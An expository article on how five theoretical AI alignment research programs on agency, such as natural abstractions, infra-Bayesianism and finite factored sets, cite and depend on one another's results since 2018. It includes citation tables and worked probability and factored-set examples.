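# Citation and reuse of results among theories of agents in AI alignment since 2018

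## The five research programs and how to tell a citation from a dependence

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Part of the field is theoretical and concerns what makes something an agent, what it means for an agent to have a goal or a concept, and where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Since 2018, researchers in five small programs have tried to answer such questions with mathematics. The programs are natural abstractions, infra-Bayesianism, Cartesian frames (together with their successor, finite factored sets), selection theorems, and agent boundaries. The researchers publish largely on the same two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and several of them comment on each other's drafts. A reader can check separately whether one program has used another's results by looking at its proofs, because any definition or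 theorem that a proof depends on has to appear in it.

### A common starting point

The programs all descend from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a group of essays by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The essays contrast two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, sending in button presses and receiving pixels, and he can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is too small to store an accurate model of that world, she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and her choice is itself a fact about the world. The usual theories of rational action describe Alexei. AIXI, for example, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, considers all computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside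 any environment it considers. No comparable theory exists for Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four overlapping subproblems: decision theory, world-models that fit inside the agent, delegation to a more capable successor, and keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole.

According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, the essays first came out in 2018, an article version followed in early 2019, and all versions were substantially revised in August 2020. 2018 is a useful dividing line because several of the later programs took up problems from the essays. Garrabrant on Cartesian frames, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel on infra-Bayesianism, and Andrew Critch on boundaries all mention embedded agency in their opening texts. Earlier work is a shared background for all the programs, so if two of them cite Judea Pearl on causality, or the 2016 work on logical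 induction by Garrabrant and others, this shows a common source and not contact between them.

### The programs

John Wentworth began the work on natural abstractions, and David Lorell later joined him. They ask whether very different minds would arrive at the same concepts because the world itself favours those concepts. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth starts from the idea that only a small part of the information about a system matters far away from it. Describing the molecules of a gas takes an enormous list of positions and velocities, but someone across the room needs little more than pressure, volume and temperature. His Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, include a numerical example of how steeply the remaining information falls away, in which the strengths of the separate statistical links are 598,000, then 121, then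 0.19, and keep falling. The central object today is the natural latent, roughly a hidden quantity that explains why several parts of the data go together and can be worked out from any of those parts. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell use it to say when one agent can count on translating its concepts into another's.

Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel, is a theory for an agent whose hypotheses are all false. Ordinary Bayesian learning starts from a list of possible worlds, each with a probability, and many of its guarantees require the true world to be on the list, an assumption called realizability. Demski and Garrabrant had already described what can go wrong without it. For instance, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, or its probabilities may not match the frequencies it observes. An agent smaller than its world can hardly satisfy the assumption, so Kosoy and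 Appel allow a hypothesis to leave questions open, as a forecaster does who says only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 percent. Statisticians call such a set of probability distributions a credal set. The mathematical wiki nLab explains in its entry *infra-Bayesianism* that the program's central object, the infradistribution, generalises this concept. The theory first appeared in a series of forum posts, beginning with Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor is Appel's pen name). Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy about the series on his podcast, AXRP (2021). Kosoy and Appel now send beginners to a later introduction by Brittany Gelb because their own notation is out of date.

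Garrabrant studies what options an agent has when nobody has fixed the boundary between agent and environment in advance. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) builds a frame from a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule giving the possible world that results from each pair. In its running example, the agent carries an umbrella or does not, the weather brings rain or sun, and the four combinations are the possible worlds. A different frame over the same four worlds could count the weather among the agent's choices. By June 2021, when he appeared on episode 9 of AXRP, Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, which describe a set of possible worlds as a product of independent factors. His talk slides, *Finite Factored Sets*, list a "Cartesian Frames Successor" among the intended applications.

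Wentworth also started the program on selection theorems, with the post *Selection Theorems* (28 September 2021). It studies what internal structure a system will have if evolution, a market or machine-learning training has favoured it for performing well. Existing examples include the coherence theorems, which show that a strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility if no rival strategy dominates it by doing at least as well in every case and better in some. Wentworth thought these theorems illustrated the idea well but described real agents poorly, partly because they assume that an agent interacts with the world only through a specified set of bets. The program is united by a form of theorem rather than by a central mathematical object such as a frame or an infradistribution. Wentworth invites newcomers to supply more of these theorems, and expects most of the core ideas to merge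 one day into a few fundamental theorems of agency.

In 2022 Critch introduced agent boundaries, layers that separate a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a fence around a yard or a national border. *«Boundaries», Part 1* motivates the idea with bargaining theory, where the standard solutions assume that each side has a fixed fallback if talks fail. Critch argues that the fallback is fixed only if something protects it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, published that October, defines a boundary mathematically as an approximate, directed Markov blanket, one part of which carries influence outward while another carries it inward. Chris Lakin then explained the idea in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* and built a forum page for it, *Boundaries / Membranes* (2023). That page lists several posts by David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and wants to use boundaries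 to specify what safe AI must leave alone.

Two of the five programs, selection theorems and natural abstractions, have the same founder. On AXRP's episode 15 (2022), Wentworth discussed them as parts of a single plan for understanding agency, so an idea that appears in both may be one person reusing his own work. The boundaries with other programs are also unclear. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, puts the program's size at one to ten full-time researchers and lists among its outputs both Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation and the factored space models that grew out of Garrabrant's finite factored sets. Under that classification, some links between programs become links within one. It is safer to compare particular texts and treat the program names as approximate labels.

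### The probability the comparisons need

Nearly all the later comparisons use the same half-dozen ideas from probability theory. A standard example, which Garrabrant borrows in his slides on finite factored sets, can illustrate most of them. In it, the season affects whether a sprinkler runs and whether it rains, the sprinkler and the rain both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wet pavement is slippery.

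A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each, such as Rain, with the values yes and no. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z) for all values x, y and z. For example, sprinklers run in the dry months, so a running sprinkler is evidence against rain if the season is unknown. Once the season is known, the sprinkler gives no further evidence about rain, so the two are conditionally independent given the season.

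Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If a friend reports a fair coin toss without error, the report and the toss share 1 bit. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, they share about 0.53 bits, and if the friend is guessing, they share none. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, so theorists can use it to quantify "almost independent." Critch does this when he measures in bits how much a boundary leaks.

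A Bayes net is a diagram like the one of the pavement, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every other variable that isn't downstream of it. The probability of a complete set of values is therefore a product of smaller terms, here P(season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(rain | season) · P(wet | sprinkler, rain) · P(slippery | wet).

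In such a diagram, the Markov blanket of a variable is the set of variables that, once known, make it independent of the rest. The blanket of Slippery is Wet alone, and the blanket of Rain is Season, Wet and Sprinkler. Sprinkler is included because, when the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain much more likely. Writers on agents apply the same idea to whole systems, looking for variables that, once known, make the inside of the system independent of the outside.

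A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a modeller posits to explain the observations. For example, someone with a year of sprinkler and rainfall records but no calendar might posit a hidden two-valued variable to explain why the two vary together. That variable would in effect be the season.

### Four degrees of use

When one work mentions another, the mention can carry very different weight. A four-step scale separates the cases: courtesy reference, comparison, translation, dependence.

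A courtesy reference is a citation that an editor could delete without changing any definition, proof or conclusion. In the opening of *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch complains that most formal descriptions of rational agents leave out boundaries. He exempts a few "isolated pockets of research on embedded agency", citing Demski and Garrabrant in parentheses, but his argument would be the same without that citation.

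A comparison describes how two frameworks resemble or differ without proving anything about the relationship. Critch writes that his notion of a boundary is "almost exactly the same concept" as the one in Cartesian frames, and gives two main differences. He wants to cover living systems that may not behave much like agents, and he wants boundaries that can bend or let things through over time, whereas Garrabrant's theory assumes a fixed boundary. This comparison is useful to a reader who knows both frameworks, but it isn't enough to carry a theorem from one to the other.

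A translation is a construction that turns the objects of one framework into objects of another. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* contains a small one, from Cartesian frames to game theory, which is outside the five programs. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are the environment's options, and whose entries are possible worlds. Given two utility functions, one for the agent and one for the environment, replacing each world with its pair of utilities produces the payoff table of a normal-form game. Garrabrant notes that it is a bit odd to give an environment a utility function, but the construction still works.

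A work depends on one it cites if it would fail without what it takes from that source. For example, *Logical Induction* showed that a logical inductor, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, can be built as a market. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth reports extending this result in his own research to show that any logical inductor behaves like a market. His theorem could not be stated without the earlier definition of a logical inductor. Logical induction dates from 2016, so this example belongs to the common inheritance.

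One can place a mention on the scale with a removal test, by deleting from the citing work everything it takes from the cited one and checking what no longer holds. In an invented example, Ames defines a summary of a physical system as any quantity, computed from the system's state, that makes distant events independent of the remaining details. She proves that every finite system has a smallest summary, which can be computed from any other summary. Later, Brook writes a paper about two robots that must agree on rules for running a power station even though each has its own instruments.

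If Brook's introduction remarks that "others have studied summaries (Ames)", the sentence can be deleted without loss. If Brook says that his treaty terms resemble Ames's summaries except that they may change over time, deleting the remark gives the reader less context but removes no result. If Brook devotes a section to building one of Ames's summaries out of each treaty term and checking that it meets her definition, that section depends on Ames, but the rest of the paper doesn't. Finally, Brook's main theorem might say that the robots can always find a term that both of them understand. If his proof starts from Ames's theorem that the station has a smallest summary, then argues that each robot can compute it from its own summary and so both can refer to it, removing Ames leaves the main theorem without a proof.

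Some cases need judgment. In a paper wholly devoted to translation, the upper two steps coincide because the paper fails if either framework is removed, and "translation" is then the more informative label. If Brook could prove Ames's theorem afresh in half a page, his paper as written would still depend on hers, but a fair verdict should mention how easily he could remove the dependence. Borrowed vocabulary can also mislead. If Brook writes "summary" throughout but every proof still works when an editor replaces the word with "report", he has borrowed only the word, not the concept. The test removes the borrowed material itself, not just the reference to it. If Brook had copied out Ames's theorem without naming her, his paper would still depend on it completely, even though a citation index would show no link.

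### What a count of citations misses

Citation counts are unusually poor evidence of dependence among these programs. Most of the work appears as forum posts, where the closest thing to a citation index is an automatic list of pages that link to a post. The list under *Selection Theorems* has more than fifty entries. One is Kosoy's 2023 report on the state of her research agenda, which looks like contact between two programs. Others include a newsletter, career advice, assorted comments, and the announcement and results of a writing contest, each listed twice because the organisers posted on two forums. The list doesn't distinguish posts that use a selection theorem from posts that recommend reading about them.

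Credit for a single result can also spread over several texts. Wentworth worked out much of the theory of natural abstractions in informal posts, and *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, later gave formal proofs of several of his results. Researchers who need one of those theorems may reasonably cite either version, so a citation count would split their reliance on the same result between two sources.

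The opposite error, a real influence with no citation, is also easy to document. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of Garrabrant's theory to philosophers. Its bibliography has twenty entries, nearly all in decision theory, philosophy and mathematics, and includes neither *Embedded Agency* nor any text from the other four programs. A year earlier, in the forum post that launched the same theory, Garrabrant had pointed to *Embedded Agency* in his opening list of what is wrong with traditional models of agency. The paper owed the same intellectual debt but was written for a different audience. In the acknowledgements, Garrabrant and colleagues thank Appel, Critch, Demski and Eisenstat, among others, for discussion and for comments on drafts. Appel is a founder of infra-Bayesianism and Critch later founded the work on boundaries, so people from three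 programs had discussed the paper, though its references don't show it.

Such conversations appear throughout the record. Garrabrant wrote *Boundaries vs Frames* as a partial reply to a draft that Critch had not yet published, and the two sorted out their terminology in the comments. In the published version of that draft, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch credits Wentworth with work on Markov blankets that Critch had seen presented at several AI safety meetings, though a talk cannot be cited the way a theorem can. In the comments on Wentworth's post on selection theorems, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to an essay he had written with a co-author on the possible forms of an agent's goals. Wentworth replied that it was "a perfect reference" for one of his next posts. The post itself does not mention this exchange.

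A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that there was no influence, especially among so few people. Questions, examples and a taste for certain kinds of definition can pass between two researchers in conversation and leave no trace in print. Acknowledgements don't show how large an influence was, since thanks for comments may refer to anything from a corrected typo to a rescued proof. Reliance on a theorem is easier to trace, because the proof that uses it is incomplete without it. A reader who knows both works can find the borrowed step even if it isn't cited.

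## What the formal papers cite

Six formal papers from three of the five programs contain a total of 111 references, none of them to a text from another program. The founding texts of the other two programs, selection theorems and agent boundaries, are forum posts, so the count leaves out those programs' own references but would include any citations of their work.

Half of the papers belong to Garrabrant's line of work. Garrabrant and colleagues presented Cartesian frames to philosophers in September 2021. In the same month, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) set out the successor theory, which *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restated in the language of random variables. Two papers come from infra-Bayesianism and deal with multi-armed bandits and related problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs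 it has to learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) attached a set of possible probability distributions to each option instead of a single one, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the approach to a wider class of decisions. The remaining paper, Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents*, comes from work on natural abstractions.

In the table, "own program" means earlier work by the same program or its founders, and "shared inheritance" means *Embedded Agency* and the work on logical induction.

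| Paper | Version counted | References | Another program | Own program | Shared inheritance | Outside literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Cartesian Frames* | September 2021 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| Garrabrant, *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* | September 2021 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Kosoy, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | thesis, 10 May 2024 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
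| Garrabrant and colleagues, *Factored Space Models* | December 2024 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Appel and Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* | 27 June 2025 | 27 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| *Natural Latents* | 5 September 2025 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | 111 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 103 |

The counts apply only to these versions. Kosoy's thesis, for example, became an article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and the article's reference list may differ.

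Zeros from the two papers of September 2021 are weaker evidence than zeros from the four papers of 2024 and 2025. When the 2021 papers came out, Critch had not yet written about boundaries, and Wentworth published his call for selection theorems only at the end of that September, so Garrabrant could have cited little besides natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism. All five programs existed by the time of the four later papers, which have 81 references in total.

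Drawing the lines between programs differently would change the total only slightly. If Cartesian frames and finite factored sets counted as separate programs, there would be one link, since Garrabrant's paper on factored sets cites his introduction to Cartesian frames. Another possible link is that *Factored Space Models*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, cites *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. The latter's main result is a theorem of the kind Wentworth had asked for, although it comes from academic research on causality. The citation is a courtesy reference, since it supports a sentence in the opening paragraph about why causal models matter and no later proof uses the result. Counting both links would make the total two out of 111.

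### What the papers rely on instead

The infra-Bayesian papers draw mainly on learning theory, the mathematics of how quickly an algorithm can learn to predict or to act well. Of the 27 references in Appel and Kosoy, 22 are to work on bandits, reinforcement learning and similar decision problems, including Kosoy's own thesis. The thesis has 22 references, which are more mixed and include seven works on bandits, four on decision theory and imprecise probability, and seven on general mathematics such as convex geometry and information theory.

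Several of these papers rely on the results they cite. Kosoy's main theorem limits regret, roughly the reward an agent forgoes while it is still learning. One step of the proof shows that when the agent picks the same option many times, the average outcome stays close to what the true hypothesis allows. That step uses a 1995 theorem by A. A. Giannopoulos on the geometry of finite-dimensional spaces, and the proof as written would have a gap without it. Appel and Kosoy rely even more on the work of Dylan Foster and his co-authors, who introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, a measure of how hard it is to learn to act well in a given class of problems. Appel and Kosoy redefine the coefficient for hypotheses that allow many probability distributions, adapt its accompanying algorithm, and prove their main upper bound for the adapted algorithm.

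*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once, and translates an older problem, called apple tasting, into this setting. In apple tasting, the learner must answer 0 or 1 each time and gets feedback only after answering 1, much as one finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Kosoy replaces the answer 1 in each apple-tasting hypothesis with the set {1}, and the answer 0 with the set {0, 1}. She then proves that the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is the same in both problems. Such a translation would count as strong contact if it led to another of the five programs.

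*Cartesian Frames* draws on philosophy. Eight of its twenty references are to works on decisions and games, which provide most of the paper's motivation. They include Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* and Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*. Four references are about signalling and the evolution of language, three about groups as agents, two about logic, and only one, by Iason Gabriel, about AI. The reference list is a poor guide to the source of the mathematics. The paper's central definitions come from the theory of Chu spaces, and Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a Cartesian frame is exactly what mathematicians call a Chu space. Only one reference, a 1979 book by Michael Barr, is from that branch of mathematics, though a footnote also links to an online guide.

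*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* has a short and unusual reference list. Garrabrant begins from Judea Pearl's method of inferring causes from statistics, but says that his own approach differs technically and that "the rest of the paper will stand alone," so by his account the theorems don't depend on Pearl's work. He also cites Gary Drescher and Vladimir Nesov for one decision-making puzzle each, and uses the puzzles to illustrate his definition of what it means for an agent to observe something. Another citation is to an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. Garrabrant had counted the ways of writing a finite set as a product of factors, was surprised that the encyclopedia lacked the resulting sequence, and added it himself.

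*Factored Space Models* is much closer to academic work on causality. Six of its references are to research on causal abstraction, which relates a detailed causal model of a system to a coarser one. Others are to textbooks on causal graphs and to earlier attempts to handle variables that are functions of one another. Garrabrant and colleagues also translate Bayes nets into their own framework, by building a factored space model from any Bayes net and proving that the net's variables have the same independences in both. Near the end they cite *Discovering Agents*, by Zachary Kenton and others, for the idea that an agent is a system whose actions are caused by its model of their consequences. The citation is part of a speculative remark about future uses, and none of the theorems depends on it.

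Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* relies little on other people's work and cites only five sources. It cites the philosopher W. V. O. Quine for the problem that two theories can make the same predictions with different inner workings. Three other references are evidence that neural networks learn concepts people can recognise, or that separate networks come to represent things in similar ways. The fifth is Pearl's *Causality*, cited for the standard use of the diagrams in which the paper's equations are written. Wentworth and Lorell explain their own version of the notation and prove the rules for manipulating it in an appendix, so a reader could follow the argument without opening any of the five works.

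### Where two programs cite the same work

Pearl's *Causality* is the only outside work in the reference lists of two programs. *Natural Latents* and *Factored Space Models* both cite the 2009 edition, and Garrabrant's 2021 paper cites the first edition, from 2000. The infra-Bayesian lists in the table share no outside work with the other four, even where their subjects overlap. For instance, Kosoy and *Cartesian Frames* cite different books on decision theory.

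The shared reference to Pearl does reflect a common problem. If one variable is a function of others, as an average is a function of the numbers that go into it, generally no causal graph matches all the independences among them exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues replace causal graphs with something else for this reason. Wentworth and Lorell also deal with such variables throughout, because a natural latent must be computable, at least approximately, from each part of the data alone. They keep the graphs, but in *Natural Latents* a graph means only that a probability distribution splits into certain factors, and it may leave out further independences. The difficulty that Garrabrant and his co-authors describe therefore doesn't affect Wentworth and Lorell's proofs. Neither paper compares the two approaches, though a short comparison would have been easy to write and both papers use the temperature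 of a gas as an example.

The formal papers overlap much more in their authors than in their references, so the authors probably knew of each other's work. Leon Lang, a co-author of *Factored Space Models* (2024), had also co-written the 2023 review that gave formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, but the 2024 paper doesn't cite that review. Another co-author is Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of condensation is close to natural abstractions. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Eisenstat developed earlier ideas and examples from which factored space models grew.

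A second shared source, the work on logical induction, comes from the programs' common background. Garrabrant cites the 2016 paper, and Appel and Kosoy cite its 2017 conference version, whose authors include Garrabrant and Critch. To forecast well when every hypothesis leaves some questions open, Appel and Kosoy design an algorithm that imitates a prediction market. They credit the idea to three earlier works, including the logical induction paper. They call it an inspiration and derive their own performance bounds, so they borrow an idea rather than a theorem. This is still the most substantial link in any of the six reference lists to work by founders of other programs, though that work is older than all five programs.

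### Papers and forum posts

A handful of forum posts contain at least four links to a fellow program, while the six formal papers contain none. Critch compares his boundaries with Cartesian frames in the first post of his series, and in a later one he credits Wentworth with earlier work on Markov blankets. Garrabrant devoted a whole post to frames and boundaries. Kosoy's 2023 report on her research agenda links to Wentworth's post on selection theorems.

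Half of those links come from Critch, whose program has no paper in the table, so the contrast might be between programs rather than kinds of publication. Comparing each researcher's posts with their own papers is a fairer test. Garrabrant discussed boundaries on the forum, but *Factored Space Models* cites nothing on them. Kosoy linked to selection theorems in 2023 but cited no other program in her 2024 thesis or her 2025 paper with Appel. Two researchers are a small sample, but both have fewer links to other programs in their formal papers than in their posts.

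The papers also leave out much of their own programs' history. Kosoy's thesis cites none of the forum posts in which she and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, and *Natural Latents* cites none of Wentworth's posts on abstraction, which date back to at least 2021. Because the papers omit even their own programs' posts, the missing references to other programs are weaker evidence of how the researchers regard each other.

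Formal papers can cite forum posts, and some do. Three of the ten references in Garrabrant's paper on factored sets are to LessWrong posts, and *Cartesian Frames* cites the forum series it grew out of. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites two of Kosoy's Alignment Forum posts, from 2018 and 2023, along with her thesis and two later publications.

The acknowledgements in the factored-sets paper, like those in *Cartesian Frames*, show contact between researchers that does not appear in the references. Garrabrant thanks Appel, Critch and Eisenstat for discussion and feedback. Kosoy thanks Appel, her collaborator in the same program, for reading drafts and finding errors. Wentworth and Lorell thank only their funders.

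The posts mostly add links on the lower steps of the scale. If Critch had repeated his remarks about Cartesian frames and about Wentworth in a formal paper, the formal papers would contain two more links between programs, but no additional proof would depend on another program's theorem.

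## From Cartesian frames to finite factored sets to factored space models

Reuse should be easiest to find where a researcher builds on his own earlier work. Garrabrant introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 and finite factored sets in 2021, but no proof about finite factored sets uses a theorem about Cartesian frames. In 2024, he and five co-authors restated finite factored sets in another notation, as factored space models, and gave a new proof of the main theorem.

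### What an agent can ensure or prevent

The table that makes up a Cartesian frame is a function that maps each pair of options, a from the agent's set A and e from the environment's set E, to a world a · e in the set W.

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an agent that can choose whether to ask for chocolate. The environment may offer only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The agent gets chocolate if it asks and there is any, and fruit otherwise. It enjoys chocolate at level 3 and either fruit at level 2. If the worlds record only the level of enjoyment, the kind of fruit doesn't matter, so the four columns, one for each possible offer, form two pairs of duplicates. Deleting one column from each pair leaves a two-by-two frame.

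| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Garrabrant's 2020 introduction to the theory uses such a table to determine what an agent can do. The agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. Here the agent can ensure the ordinary snack and prevent the better one, in both cases by not asking. It can't ensure the better snack, because even the row for asking contains a 2. These definitions don't use probability, so the results would be the same if chocolate were almost always available.

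Cartesian frames are Chu spaces, so they inherit a definition of a morphism, or map, from one frame to another. A morphism from C to D consists of two functions. The function g maps each of the agent's options in C to one in D, and h maps each of the environment's options in D to one in C. They must satisfy a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every agent option a in C and environment option f in D. Here · and ⋆ are the rules in C and D that combine an agent option and an environment option into a world, so the equation requires matching options to lead to the same world. For instance, suppose a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway discovers a third road through the countryside. Mapping each old route and each kind of weather to itself gives a morphism from the driver's old frame to the new one.

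The theory defines a subagent using morphisms. It starts with a frame, written ⊥, in which the agent picks a world and the environment has only one option. A frame C is a subagent of a frame D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be split into a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Roughly, this means that C's agent affects the world only through D.

There are two simple kinds of subagent. A driver who has promised to avoid the country road is an additive subagent of the same driver without that promise, because the environment is the same but the driver has fewer options. A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent of the team. Each of the team's options combines its members' choices, and each member's environment includes the other members. The main theorem of *Cartesian Frames* is that every subagent relation combines these two kinds. If C is a subagent of D, then D could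 commit to some of its options so that C is a member of the resulting team. If the later work depended on frames, one would look for a theorem like this in it.

### Sets written as products

A partition divides a set into parts that don't overlap. One can think of it as a question about the set's elements, with one part for each answer. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a collection of such questions, called factors. Each factor has more than one possible answer, and every combination of answers picks out exactly one element.

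In his 2021 talk, Garrabrant uses the set {0, 1, 2, 3} and the questions "small or large?" and "even or odd?". These factorise the set because each pair of answers picks out exactly one number. For example, only 3 is both large and odd. The size of a set is the product of the number of answers to each question, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorisation, which uses the single question "which element is it?". A set of four has four factorisations, and a set of six has 61. The theory treats one factorisation as basic, although in his 2022 reply to Critch, Garrabrant doubted that the world has a single true one.

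An element's values on the factors determine everything else about it. The history of a partition X is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of X. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one other factor.

Garrabrant illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell lives or dies at every step according to its own state and its neighbours'. The factors are the cells' starting states. The history of one cell's state after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25 that includes the first nine. The earlier state is therefore strictly before the later one. If two cells are far enough apart, their histories share no starting cells, so their states are orthogonal.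 Garrabrant compares a history to the past light cone of an event in physics, the region from which a signal could have reached the event.

Garrabrant wanted a theory of time because agents seem to produce causal loops. A chess player chooses a move by predicting its consequences, and the move then causes them. If a diagram uses one variable for both the prediction and the outcome, that variable comes both before and after the move. He suggests treating the prediction as a coarser description of the outcome. In a factored set, a coarser partition is never later than a finer one, because the factors that determine the finer partition also determine the coarser one. The prediction can then come before the move, and the detailed outcome after it. This proposal is in the speculative part of his paper, and he doesn't develop it into a theorem about agents.

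### Two coins and the fundamental theorem

Suppose someone tosses two coins. There are four possible results, and the factors are the first coin and the second coin. The exclusive-or (XOR) of the coins is whether they differ. The history of each coin is that coin alone, but the history of XOR contains both coins, since neither alone determines it. XOR is therefore strictly after each coin and orthogonal to neither, while the coins are orthogonal to each other.

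With fair coins, XOR is nevertheless statistically independent of each coin. The probability that the first coin lands heads and the coins differ is 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. If the first coin instead lands heads with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, and the second with probability q, the probability that the first lands heads and the coins differ is p(1 − q). Independence requires this to equal p × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q], which simplifies to 1 − q = q. XOR is independent of the first coin only if the second coin is fair.

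Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example in *Factored Space Models* but name the wrong coin. They give the first coin a 51 percent chance of one result and conclude that it is no longer independent of the coins' XOR. If the second coin is still fair, however, the second coin loses its independence instead, because the coins differ 49 percent of the time when the second coin shows one side and 51 percent when it shows the other. The error doesn't affect any of their theorems.

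The theory's main result, the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, connects histories with probability. A probability distribution respects the factors if it makes them independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its answers. The theorem states that two partitions are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given it in every distribution that respects the factors. The two coins meet this condition because they are independent for all values of p and q, but XOR and the first coin do not, since they are independent only for special values.

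The words "given a third" require a more careful definition of history. The history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors that meets two conditions. First, if E has happened, the answers to those factors determine X. Second, combining the answers to those factors from one element of E with the remaining answers from another always gives an element of E. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for each answer to Z, their histories given that answer share no factors.

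The second condition matters if, for example, the coins are known to match. Only two results remain, heads-heads and tails-tails. Taking the first coin from one result and the second from the other produces a mismatch, which lies outside E. Given a match, each coin's history must therefore include both factors, so the coins are no longer orthogonal. This is correct, because each coin's result now determines the other's.

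Garrabrant proves the theorem by assigning a polynomial to each event, with a variable for each possible answer to each factor. Replacing the variables with probabilities gives the probability of the event. He shows that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when Q(z) · Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) = Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z) for all answers x, y and z, where Q is the polynomial of an event. This is the usual equation for conditional independence with polynomials in place of probabilities. If the probabilities satisfy the equation for every distribution that respects the factors, the two sides must be the same polynomial. The hardest step uses the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible factors in only one way.

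The theorem suggests a way to infer temporal order from statistics. Suppose many observations of two bits, X and Y, show that X is independent of their XOR, Z, and that Z isn't constant. If the independence reflects orthogonality, the histories of X and Z have no factors in common. X can be worked out from Y and Z together, so every factor in X's history must be in Y's. By the same reasoning, Y's history also contains Z's, which isn't empty because Z isn't constant. Y's history therefore contains everything in X's and more, so X is strictly before Y. As Garrabrant points out in the talk, Pearl's method can't be used to infer any order from two variables.

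This argument can go wrong when the coins are fair, because their XOR is then independent of both coins and the same reasoning would put each coin strictly before the other. Garrabrant acknowledged the difficulty in a 2021 interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. He said that both his framework and Pearl's set aside exact coincidences such as a probability of one half, although a reasoner with no reason to prefer heads or tails would choose exactly that probability. He considered adding symmetries to the theory, such as a rule that two factors can swap places, but expected that the fundamental theorem wouldn't carry over in the same form. In the paper, he calls the problem a major obstacle to one of his hopes, that of finding a causal order among mathematical statements from the probabilities that logical induction assigns to them.

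### What passed from frames to factored sets

Garrabrant told Filan that when he finished the work on Cartesian frames, he was dissatisfied with their starting point. A frame begins with a function from A × E to W, and he felt that this function ought to be derived from something simpler. Mathematicians can define a function as a relation that meets certain extra conditions, and he wanted a similar account of the product A × E. In his view, it is a product because one can change the agent's option without changing the environment's. Trying to explain what this involves led him to orthogonality. The question he answered with factored sets therefore came from his work on frames, which is a substantial influence even though it doesn't appear in any proof.

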